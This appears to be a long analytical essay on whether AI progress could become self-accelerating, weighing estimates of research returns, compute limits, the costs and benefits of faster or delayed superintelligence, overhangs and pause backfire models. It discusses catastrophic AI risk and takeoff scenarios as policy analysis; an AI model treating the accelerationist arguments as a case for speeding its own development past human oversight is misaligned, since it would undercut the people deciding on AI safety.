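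The largest remaining uncertainty is how fast efficiency is improving. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw gives an explosion, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress gave an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

The figure of 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 based on the falling prices of open models. The rest is split equally among 0.99 for language model pre-training, 0.92 for image recognition and 0.09 for the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale. The price estimate alone would give a return of 1.36, and the scale-independent estimate alone would give 0.10.

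The denominator, growth in research effort, is just as debatable. If experiment compute counts as a research input, research effort has grown at about 1.15 a year, and the efficiency return drops to 0.80. But research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put the return above 4. The efficiency estimates reflect work by the whole field, so the staff of a few leading labs may not be the right comparison. The baseline is near 1 because of how these choices average out, so it is only weak evidence that the true value is near 1.

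The model also doesn't fully account for two things that could speed up an explosion. In the model, AI never automates research completely, and superhuman judgement about what to research is included only as an efficiency gain on that task.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI speeds up research enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses benchmark scores to place models on a single scale. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

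returns to research × research productivity gained per index point × index points gained per unit of software progress > 1.

If software efficiency and research inputs both triple each year, the returns to research are 1. Each 2.7-fold increase in software efficiency (one natural-log unit) adds about 6.5 index points, so each index point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

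Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

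However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect has been growing and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that software improves 3× a year. With Anson Ho's best guess of 10× and the same growth in research inputs, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so a 9% gain would already be enough. The finding that feedback is still too weak therefore depends on the same uncertain rate as Tadepalli's result. Tadepalli also asks a different question, whether progress would eventually accelerate on fixed inputs if past trends in capability and efficiency continued. It could do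 so even if the feedback is too weak today.

A METR experiment gives more direct evidence about what happens when a lab pays for more automated research. AI agents tried to speed up the training of the small model used in the nanoGPT contest. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. Extra spending on human labour kept producing gains for much longer, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% speed-up. This suggests that running more copies of current agents adds little once they have found the easy improvements. But the agents' results come from a single run, and better agents might not stall at the same point.

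AI may also speed up only some kinds of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. If AI could improve only the process that uses half of a lab's training compute, then even cutting that half to zero would only double efficiency, and progress would then slow down again.

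A temporary spurt like this can still matter for AI timelines. If effective compute grew at three times its usual rate for one year and then returned to trend, every later milestone would arrive two years early. A 10× efficiency gain would save less time than that at recent growth rates. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

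### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI research needs chips as well as people, because researchers test most ideas by training models. Tadepalli cites an estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending. Another estimate suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the number of chips stays fixed, millions of automated researchers may be unable to test most of their ideas.

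How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research output, however many researchers there are. At zero, labour and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing once compute is the limit.

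Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 and got two incompatible answers. According to Tadepalli, the result was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the leading models. Given the small standard errors, sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap, which comes from the choice of what to count. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and add that nobody knows whether useful experiments need more compute as the leading models grow.

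Much of the dispute depends on that last question. Eth and Davidson argue that efficiency gains also reduce the compute needed for experiments. If software becomes ten times as efficient, a lab can train last year's models with a tenth of the compute and run ten times as many experiments on them. But if the lab uses the gain to train a better model with the same compute as before, an experiment at that model's scale still takes as much compute, and the lab can't run any more of them. The extra experiments on old models help only if their results also hold for new ones.

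There is some evidence that efficiency gains speed up AI research. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. This shows that researchers can forecast how a known design will perform at a larger scale. It is weaker evidence that they can find new designs in small experiments, because the benefits of some designs, such as multi-query attention, appear only in large models.

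Eth and Davidson also expect automated researchers to use compute better than people do. Such systems could fix errors before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early and study every result in depth. They could also improve prompts and the software that connects a model to tools, work that usually needs little compute. These replies make a complete halt less likely, but slower progress could still push returns below 1, so Eth and Davidson lowered their own range.

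A harder objection comes from gains that grow with scale. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases C from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 does nothing, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. If real progress works at all like this, automated research on fixed hardware would stall no matter how many ideas the researchers had.

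Forethought estimated how much slower past progress would have been without growth in compute. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, it found that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when training runs grew as they did historically, but about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A 13-month doubling time is a growth rate of 0.64 a year, and dividing that by Tadepalli's 0.86 for research staff gives a return of 0.74. The comparison is rough because it applies a rate for training to a condition about running models, but it suggests that estimates from a period of growing compute are too high when compute is fixed.

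The best reply is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. We can't tell from past progress whether enough such methods exist, because leading labs have never had to rely on them.

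There may at least be plenty of room for efficiency gains. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶. The brain estimate is very uncertain, and the brain's efficiency doesn't show that anyone can find its methods with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought adds that the scale of training possible when research becomes automated could matter. An intelligence explosion that began when labs could train with 10³² FLOP might be able to use many algorithms that are useless at 10²⁷.

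Training also takes time, and adding researchers doesn't directly shorten it. If each new generation of AI needs a training run of several months, progress can't double every few days. Eth and Davidson reply that labs can use part of each efficiency gain to make the next run shorter. If the first run takes two months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each is 25% shorter, they fit into eight months. But a lab can't use the same part of the gain to make the AI more capable, so returns to research would have to be further above 1 for progress to keep accelerating.

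## Why do some argue that delay costs more than haste?

If an efficiency gain brings powerful AI forward by three months, any benefits of that AI also arrive three months sooner. Accelerationists think these benefits are so large that slowing down for safety does more harm than it prevents.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an essay from October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that AI could fix many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder" (quoted in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his view that medicine is in "the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that Andreessen supports,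 treats faster technological growth as close to a goal in itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, better known for warning about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), makes the most careful recent version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill them without it. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

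The accelerationist case combines three claims, and someone can accept one without the others:

- Delay costs lives and economic growth.
- Slow progress leaves people exposed for longer to other dangers that advanced AI could reduce.
- Restraint hands power to less careful rivals or to governments.

### What is a month worth to people now alive?

About 62 million people die each year. If AI arrived one month earlier and immediately ended all deaths, the earlier arrival would save about 5 million people, or 0.06% of the world's population. Because extinction would kill everyone, arriving a month earlier saves lives on average only if it raises the risk of extinction by less than about 0.06 percentage points, or 1 chance in 1,600, if we count only people now alive.

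More generally, haste pays if

added risk < 0.063 × a × t / (1 + F) percentage points.

Here t is the number of months saved and a is the share of deaths that AI could avert. F is the total weight given to future people divided by the total weight given to everyone now alive. The table applies this to a single month and to one-off efficiency gains of 2× and 10×, which save about 3.3 and 11 months if effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

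| Assumption | One month | 2× gain | 10× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI averts all deaths | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| AI averts half of deaths | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| AI averts a tenth of deaths | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| AI averts all deaths, F = 10 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| AI averts all deaths, F = 1,000 | 0.00006 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |

*Largest added risk of extinction, in percentage points, at which haste breaks even.*

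The top row is very generous to haste because it assumes that the benefits reach everyone on the day AI arrives, and it counts lives instead of years of life. If AI cured diseases but did not stop ageing, a typical person it saved might be old and live another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years would then cut every figure to a quarter. If AI could restore the old to youthful health, as Bostrom imagines, people who died because of delay would lose about as many years as people killed by extinction, and the figures would not change.

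The table shows that the choice between haste and caution depends most on how dangerous someone thinks AI is and how quickly they expect safety research to reduce the danger. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 10% should prefer to wait a month if that month's safety work would remove more than about one part in 160 of the risk, while someone who puts it at 1% should wait only if the work would remove more than about one part in 16. People who agree about how many lives AI could save can therefore still disagree about haste. The table can't settle whether to hurry, because nobody can estimate the risk to within a tenth of a percentage point.

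### Now or never, and now or later

Bostrom's most quoted number is much larger. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

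which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, while the 0.06 figure compares launching it this month with launching it next month. A person could accept a 50% risk if the only alternative were to give up superintelligence forever, and still think it foolish to launch now if waiting a year would make it safer. The 97% figure also depends on counting a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later models allow for this.

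His timing model lets safety work reduce the risk during the wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ the rate after a successful launch and λ the rate at which the risk falls. Expected life is longest if people launch as soon as the risk has dropped to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, λ is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19% as the risk at which to launch. A world that starts at 20% risk should therefore wait only eight months.

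This short wait depends heavily on the assumed death rate. A rate of 2.5% a year matches an average of 40 years of remaining life, but it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people now alive will die decades from now, so far fewer would die during the next few years of waiting than that rate implies. The last column below shows the results with a death rate of 0.75% a year, which is close to the real one.

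| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best wait from a 20% risk, Bostrom's death rate | Best wait from a 20% risk, today's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a rising rate. Even so, for moderate safety progress, the correction turns a short pause into a wait of many years. It makes no difference in the first row, where safety research achieves almost nothing, because people would die during the wait for very little gain in safety.

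In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the best wait before launch from eight months to 2.6 years. If we also assume that life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, the best wait drops to zero. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable ones, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours speed.

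Bostrom's multiphase model is the most relevant to faster architectures. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, such a system is five years away and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year, then more slowly. If the initial risk is 20%, the best plan, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system immediately if possible and wait 1.3 years before deploying it.

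An efficient architecture could help with the swift part of the plan. The plan fails if competition then prevents anyone from slowing down, and Bostrom says any lead the front-runner has is only a few months. It also fails if the burst of safety progress never comes. Bostrom assumes the 70% rate without any measurements to support it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Delay also postpones economic growth. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should keep using it until

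value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side, the ratio of the two, is about 6. The right side is 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises until it equals the right side.

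How long society should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, with a 4% chance of extinction. These results assume a yearly extinction risk of 1%. If the risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on. Jones says both risk figures are completely made up, so how much the answer changes with the assumptions matters more than the answer itself.

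In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a person's life, so even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer life has no such limit in the model. The economic argument for haste is therefore weak unless γ is close to 1, and the case for haste rests mostly on medical advances that lengthen life.

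Like Bostrom's 97%, these cutoffs come from comparing adoption with no adoption at all. Jones adds that delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to let society pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and the corrected results favour a pause for some input values.

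### Counting future people

Some readers of Bostrom's 2026 paper rejected its focus on people now alive. One commenter on the forum version said that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the narrower view as the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view.

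Bostrom's earlier work shows how much depends on this choice. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe could mean the loss of 10²⁹ potential lives, or more than 10¹³ if only biological humans count. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay wastes less than a billionth of what the future could hold, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, arriving a month earlier would justify less than a hundred-millionth of a percentage point of added risk.

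In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk if AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The risk rises in the second case because future generations would live longer too, and because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so the population also grows faster forever. In his simpler example without that growth, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. But these figures again assume that the choice is now or never. If humanity could have the same long lives after a ten-year wait, it would lose very little of this value by waiting.

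### Does slow progress prolong other dangers?

For someone who cares mainly about future people, the best reason to hurry is that waiting has extinction risks of its own. Suppose nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other non-AI dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and safe superintelligence would remove it. Each month of delay then adds about 0.008 percentage points of extinction risk, which applies to the whole future population, however large. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs this background risk against the danger of deploying AI and finds that humanity could easily be rational to accept a few per cent risk from AI. He also draws the worrying conclusion that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

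In *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) presents the formal argument. It distinguishes state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous technology exists without a remedy, from transition risk, which comes from developing something new. It argues that faster progress shortens the time spent in each dangerous state and makes society richer, and that richer societies are willing to pay more for safety.

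If each new experiment is equally dangerous at any speed, going faster makes the experiments happen sooner but doesn't change the total transition risk. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth does increase transition risk if the yearly risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

A simple sum shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Suppose humanity has a fixed amount of development to get through at speed s. State risk builds up over a time proportional to 1/s, so it contributes σ/s. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous in proportion to speed, experiments contribute κs. The total,

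σ/s + κs,

is smallest at s = √(σ/κ). The safest speed is therefore above zero whenever existing technology is dangerous at all, but it may be well below the current one if rushing is dangerous enough.

In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies advance faster together. They say that such acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or the acceleration itself contributes to the risk. A more efficient AI architecture instead speeds up one technology, possibly the most dangerous one, and may do so before vaccines, institutions or public wealth have advanced much. Their result therefore supports economic growth in general far better than it supports faster AI.

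Rivalry between countries could also prevent greater wealth from leading to greater safety. In a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a later review of that paper, found some common objections to it weak, but others strong enough that readers should not change their views much because of the paper.

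### Who gains power if careful developers wait?

Andreessen distrusts central control as well as delay. According to Fortune (2023), he argues in his manifesto that free markets lift people out of poverty, while centralised systems have no need to look out for the individual. Bostrom has more specific concerns, including that a pause might push AI work underground or towards less cooperative states. He also warns that a pause that exempted national security could shift development to the military, with less openness and democratic oversight, and that enforcing a strict global ban might require a control apparatus that outlives its purpose.

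These dangers vary with the kind of pause. Bostrom thinks a voluntary pause by the leading developer avoids most of them, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He considers a permanent halt most likely under a tightly enforced international ban, because development could not continue elsewhere.

The argument about rivals is also a poor reason to want faster architectures across the whole field, though it is a good reason for one developer not to stop alone. Once a developer publishes a design, its rivals can use it too, so they may all reach the dangerous stage sooner but in the same order. A careful developer that kept its design secret could gain a longer lead and use the extra time to work on safety, but a secret design would help a reckless developer just as much.

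### Would earlier AI bring earlier cures?

The break-even calculation assumes that medicine improves as soon as AI arrives, but new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Bostrom makes this point himself when he doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would quickly lower death rates.

Whether this weakens the case for haste depends on the cause of the lag. If cures always follow AI by ten years, then AI that comes a month earlier brings the cures a month earlier, and accelerationists can keep most of their argument. But if cures have to wait for something that AI's arrival does not affect, such as government approval or the building of clinics in poor countries, they come on the same date either way, and haste adds risk without saving anyone. Accelerationists can answer that a superintelligence would help remove these obstacles too,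 though this is less plausible for political obstacles than for scientific ones.

Society could also speed up useful applications without hurrying towards superintelligence. For example, a more efficient architecture makes it cheaper to train a specialised model for drug discovery, and a developer could do that without training a larger general model. If the resulting drugs worked, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away, and an accelerationist would add that general AI may be the quickest way to achieve the breakthrough.

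### Can delay be undone?

A society that waits can still launch a system later, but it can't recover from launching a fatal one. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that it can be best to adopt a powerful technology later if some of its harms are irreversible. Waiting also leaves time to learn how dangerous a system is.

Bostrom's model includes safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, so testing doesn't always mean more delay. In one scenario, testing moved the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years after the system first existed and cut the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brought the launch forward by about two years and raised the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. In both scenarios, launching based on test results did better overall than a fixed wait,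 provided that decision-makers acted on the results.

Accelerationists have two good arguments against delay. The first is that delay is irreversible for the people who die during it, which is why the break-even calculation counts them. The second is that a pause may be harder to end than its supporters expect. Whenever the launch date comes, another short wait looks sensible, and Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. He thinks competition would probably prevent repeated postponement, but that it is a real danger if one dominant developer or an international body controls the timing.

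The possibility that a pause becomes permanent strengthens the case against delay. Suppose a one-year pause has a 1% chance of becoming permanent. If superintelligence would give people now alive 1,400 years of life, losing it permanently would be almost as bad for them as extinction. The pause would then have to cut the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to offset that chance, on top of the roughly 0.75 points needed to offset a year's deaths. If superintelligence offered only 20 extra years, extinction would be three times as bad as a permanent pause, and the extra cut needed would be only about a third of a point.

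## Does building sooner prevent a larger jump later?

Some people want to build powerful AI sooner for the sake of safety. They argue that the longer it takes to arrive, the more suddenly it will improve when it does, because unused chips and untried ideas pile up in the meantime. Researchers call this room for rapid gains an overhang.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which there are already enough chips to run many powerful AI systems by the time someone develops the software. A software overhang exists when much better methods are within reach but developers have not yet found or applied them. Building AI sooner can reduce one kind of overhang and increase the other.

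### From Bostrom to Altman

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises an early version of the argument, which Sandberg had presented with Carl Shulman. If the software for human-level AI is easy to develop, the first such AI will arrive when hardware is only just good enough. It will need one of the largest computers in the world, so its developers will have little capacity to run more copies, and progress will depend on hardware growth. If the software is hard to develop, chips will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing insight. Once they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger ones. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp.

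Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called this spare capacity a "computing overhang" and warned that AI systems could quickly outnumber people. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom used the idea to argue against faster chip progress. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought better hardware would bring AI sooner, let developers succeed with less understanding and leave less time to respond during the transition. He considered better hardware bad, on balance, for humanity's long-term future.

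In the discussion of an earlier chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, several readers doubted that a hardware overhang would last until human-level AI, because extra chips also help weaker systems and developers would probably buy them long before then. Labs' heavy spending on data centres fits that prediction. But even a lab with no spare chips can run many copies of a new model once its training run ends. A reader of AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run, so OpenAI could have run about 1,250 copies on the training chips.

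Sam Altman (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, used the argument to support haste. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff, where takeoff means the progress from the first artificial general intelligence to much more powerful successors. He thought shorter timelines made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang", and that a slow takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt.

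A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Lovely, in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, pointed out that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had said he wanted to avoid. In a comment on the same post, Lovely added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Altman's inconsistency doesn't make his argument wrong, but the argument depends on chips being scarce when powerful AI arrives, and the race to build AI has led companies to make far more of them.

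### A two-year halt

Suppose governments halt frontier training for two years and then lift the ban. Without the halt, the compute in the largest training run would have grown 4× a year and software would have improved 3× a year. If labs keep buying chips and improving their methods during the halt, they come out of it with 4² = 16 times the compute and 3² = 9 times the software efficiency. Their next training run can then use

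16 × 9 = 144

times as much effective compute as their last one. By the relationship that Whitfill and colleagues fitted, this would let AI complete tasks about nine times as long.

A real halt would probably produce a smaller jump. Labs buy many of their chips to train new models, and investors fund those purchases because they expect the models to earn money, so a halt could reduce chip purchases. A halt could cover research as well as training. The table shows how much of the jump would remain in each case, assuming that computing power per dollar grows 1.5× each year even if labs stop buying chips.

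| What continues during the halt | Compute | Software | Jump in effective compute | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and research | 16× | 9× | 144× | 9.4× |
| Research only | 2.25× | 9× | 20× | 3.9× |
| Chip purchases only | 16× | 1× | 16× | 3.5× |
| Neither | 2.25× | 1× | 2.25× | 1.4× |

Even the smaller jumps in the rows without chip purchases would take time, because the labs would still have to replace their old chips after the halt. The rows with research also overstate progress during the halt, because the large experiments that some discoveries need would be forbidden.

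AI Impacts doubts that labs could make up for this by moving staff and money from large training runs to better algorithms. Labs already have a strong incentive to improve their algorithms as fast as they can, and it is unclear whether people who build large training runs could easily switch to inventing new methods.

### When does a halt lead to a jump?

According to AI Impacts, a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or labs find a way around it, and if progress can catch up to where it would have been without the limit.

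A limit could end suddenly because it expires, a court strikes it down or a government panics about a foreign rival. Governments can plan for some of these cases by raising the limit in steps. If labs took two years to catch up after a two-year halt, they would make four years of progress in two, which is twice the usual pace but not an overnight jump.

Full catch-up is also unlikely, because labs learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better for a lab that had done one of 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. New models also bring in revenue, useful data and talented staff, and they help with research. A halted lab loses some of each. But new models don't always speed up progress, because a frightening new capability can lead to regulation or make developers more cautious. AI Impacts thinks that, overall, these effects make catch-up harder.

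Suppose there are two milestones. Milestone A is an AI that is useful for studying safety problems, and milestone B is an AI that could be catastrophic. Without a halt, A is one year away and B is two and a half years away. The table shows what happens if a two-year halt starts today and any catch-up is immediate.

| Scenario | A arrives | B arrives | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | 1.5 years |
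| Halt, full catch-up | Year 2 | Year 2.5 | 0.5 years |
| Halt, catch-up of one year's progress | Year 2 | Year 3.5 | 1.5 years |
| Halt, no catch-up | Year 3 | Year 4.5 | 1.5 years |

Even with full catch-up, the halt does not make the catastrophic system arrive sooner. It gives people an extra year before A but one year less between A and B. This leaves them worse off if a year with A is worth more than a year without it, which is plausible because researchers could study A directly and governments would have clearer evidence of the danger. With partial catch-up, this halt delays B by a year and leaves the time between A and B unchanged.

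There is little historical evidence that pauses lead to sudden jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* answered "No". In a later comment on the study, its author accepted land speed records as a partial case, where the catch-up did not last. The US navy between the world wars looked somewhat similar, but international tensions probably explain its growth better than technology does. The historical record may be a poor guide to AI, however. A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which gets cheaper during a pause whatever AI developers do.

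### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a halt. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) discusses language model agents, which use a model to carry out a task in many steps. At the time, companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, he argued, a little extra money later could bring a large and sudden improvement. Making the easy improvements to agents now leaves fewer for later, when investment will be higher.

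Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.9. If each later day is worth v times as much as a day now, and b days come back, speeding up pays off when

b × v > 1.

With b at 0.5, later days have to be worth more than twice as much as earlier ones. Christiano thought an extra day of technical safety work would probably be worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful, so on these numbers the gain and loss cancel. He thought later days might be worth even more for policy, because governments respond mostly to what AI can already do. His tentative support for better agents also relies on a separate claim that they are safer than larger models, because people can read and check their intermediate steps.

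The value of b depends on the kind of progress. If every kind of progress happened one day earlier, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner and no time would be regained later, so b must average zero across all kinds. Christiano expects b to be positive in neglected fields, which can grow quickly once people invest in them. For more and better chips, he thinks b is well below zero, which would make powerful AI arrive even earlier than the first effect suggests.

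If labs bought every available chip today, they could train bigger models next year, but further increases would have to wait for new chips and then new factories. This is the strongest argument for Altman's claim that haste reduces the hardware overhang, but it applies only to buying existing chips sooner, so it does not support his plan to expand the chip supply.

Christiano also thinks the risk from AI would now be lower if developers had spent $250 million to train GPT-4 in 2012, on a larger number of worse chips. Further growth would have been very expensive and easier to regulate, and the chips of the time could have run fewer copies of the model. But he thought further acceleration in 2023 was probably harmful, because society had begun to take AI seriously and labs were already on course for another five orders of magnitude of growth. All these numbers are guesses. Some researchers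 think early progress mostly attracts more money and leads to more acceleration, which Christiano considers less likely, though he doesn't think the question is settled.

### A model in which pausing backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* (2023) is an attempt to quantify the argument. Its model adds the logarithms of investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed threshold. Each of the three can improve only by a fixed amount, which progress gradually uses up.

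Because the threshold is fixed, developers who reach it with less software progress must have spent more money or used better chips. That leaves more software improvements for automated researchers to find during takeoff, and under the model's assumptions, they can make their largest and fastest gains in software. A pause in software research therefore raises the maximum speed of takeoff. So does extra spending on training, including spending on bigger data centres to shorten timelines.

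The model also includes the gap between the computing power needed to train an AI and to run it. With 100 times the investment, a lab trains an AI 10 times larger on 10 times as much data. If the training time stays the same, the lab can then run 10 times as many copies on the same chips. The model assumes that research output grows with the square root of the number of copies, so these copies do about 3.2 times as much research.

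In one simulation, investment used up its room for growth three times as fast before takeoff. This raised the maximum speed from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year without counting the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 counting them. The post describes these speeds as illustrative and several inputs as arbitrary. Most of the larger increase comes from the assumption about copies, whose effect may be greatly overestimated, according to the post. Spending more now doesn't change the speed if timelines are long enough for spending to reach its maximum before takeoff anyway.

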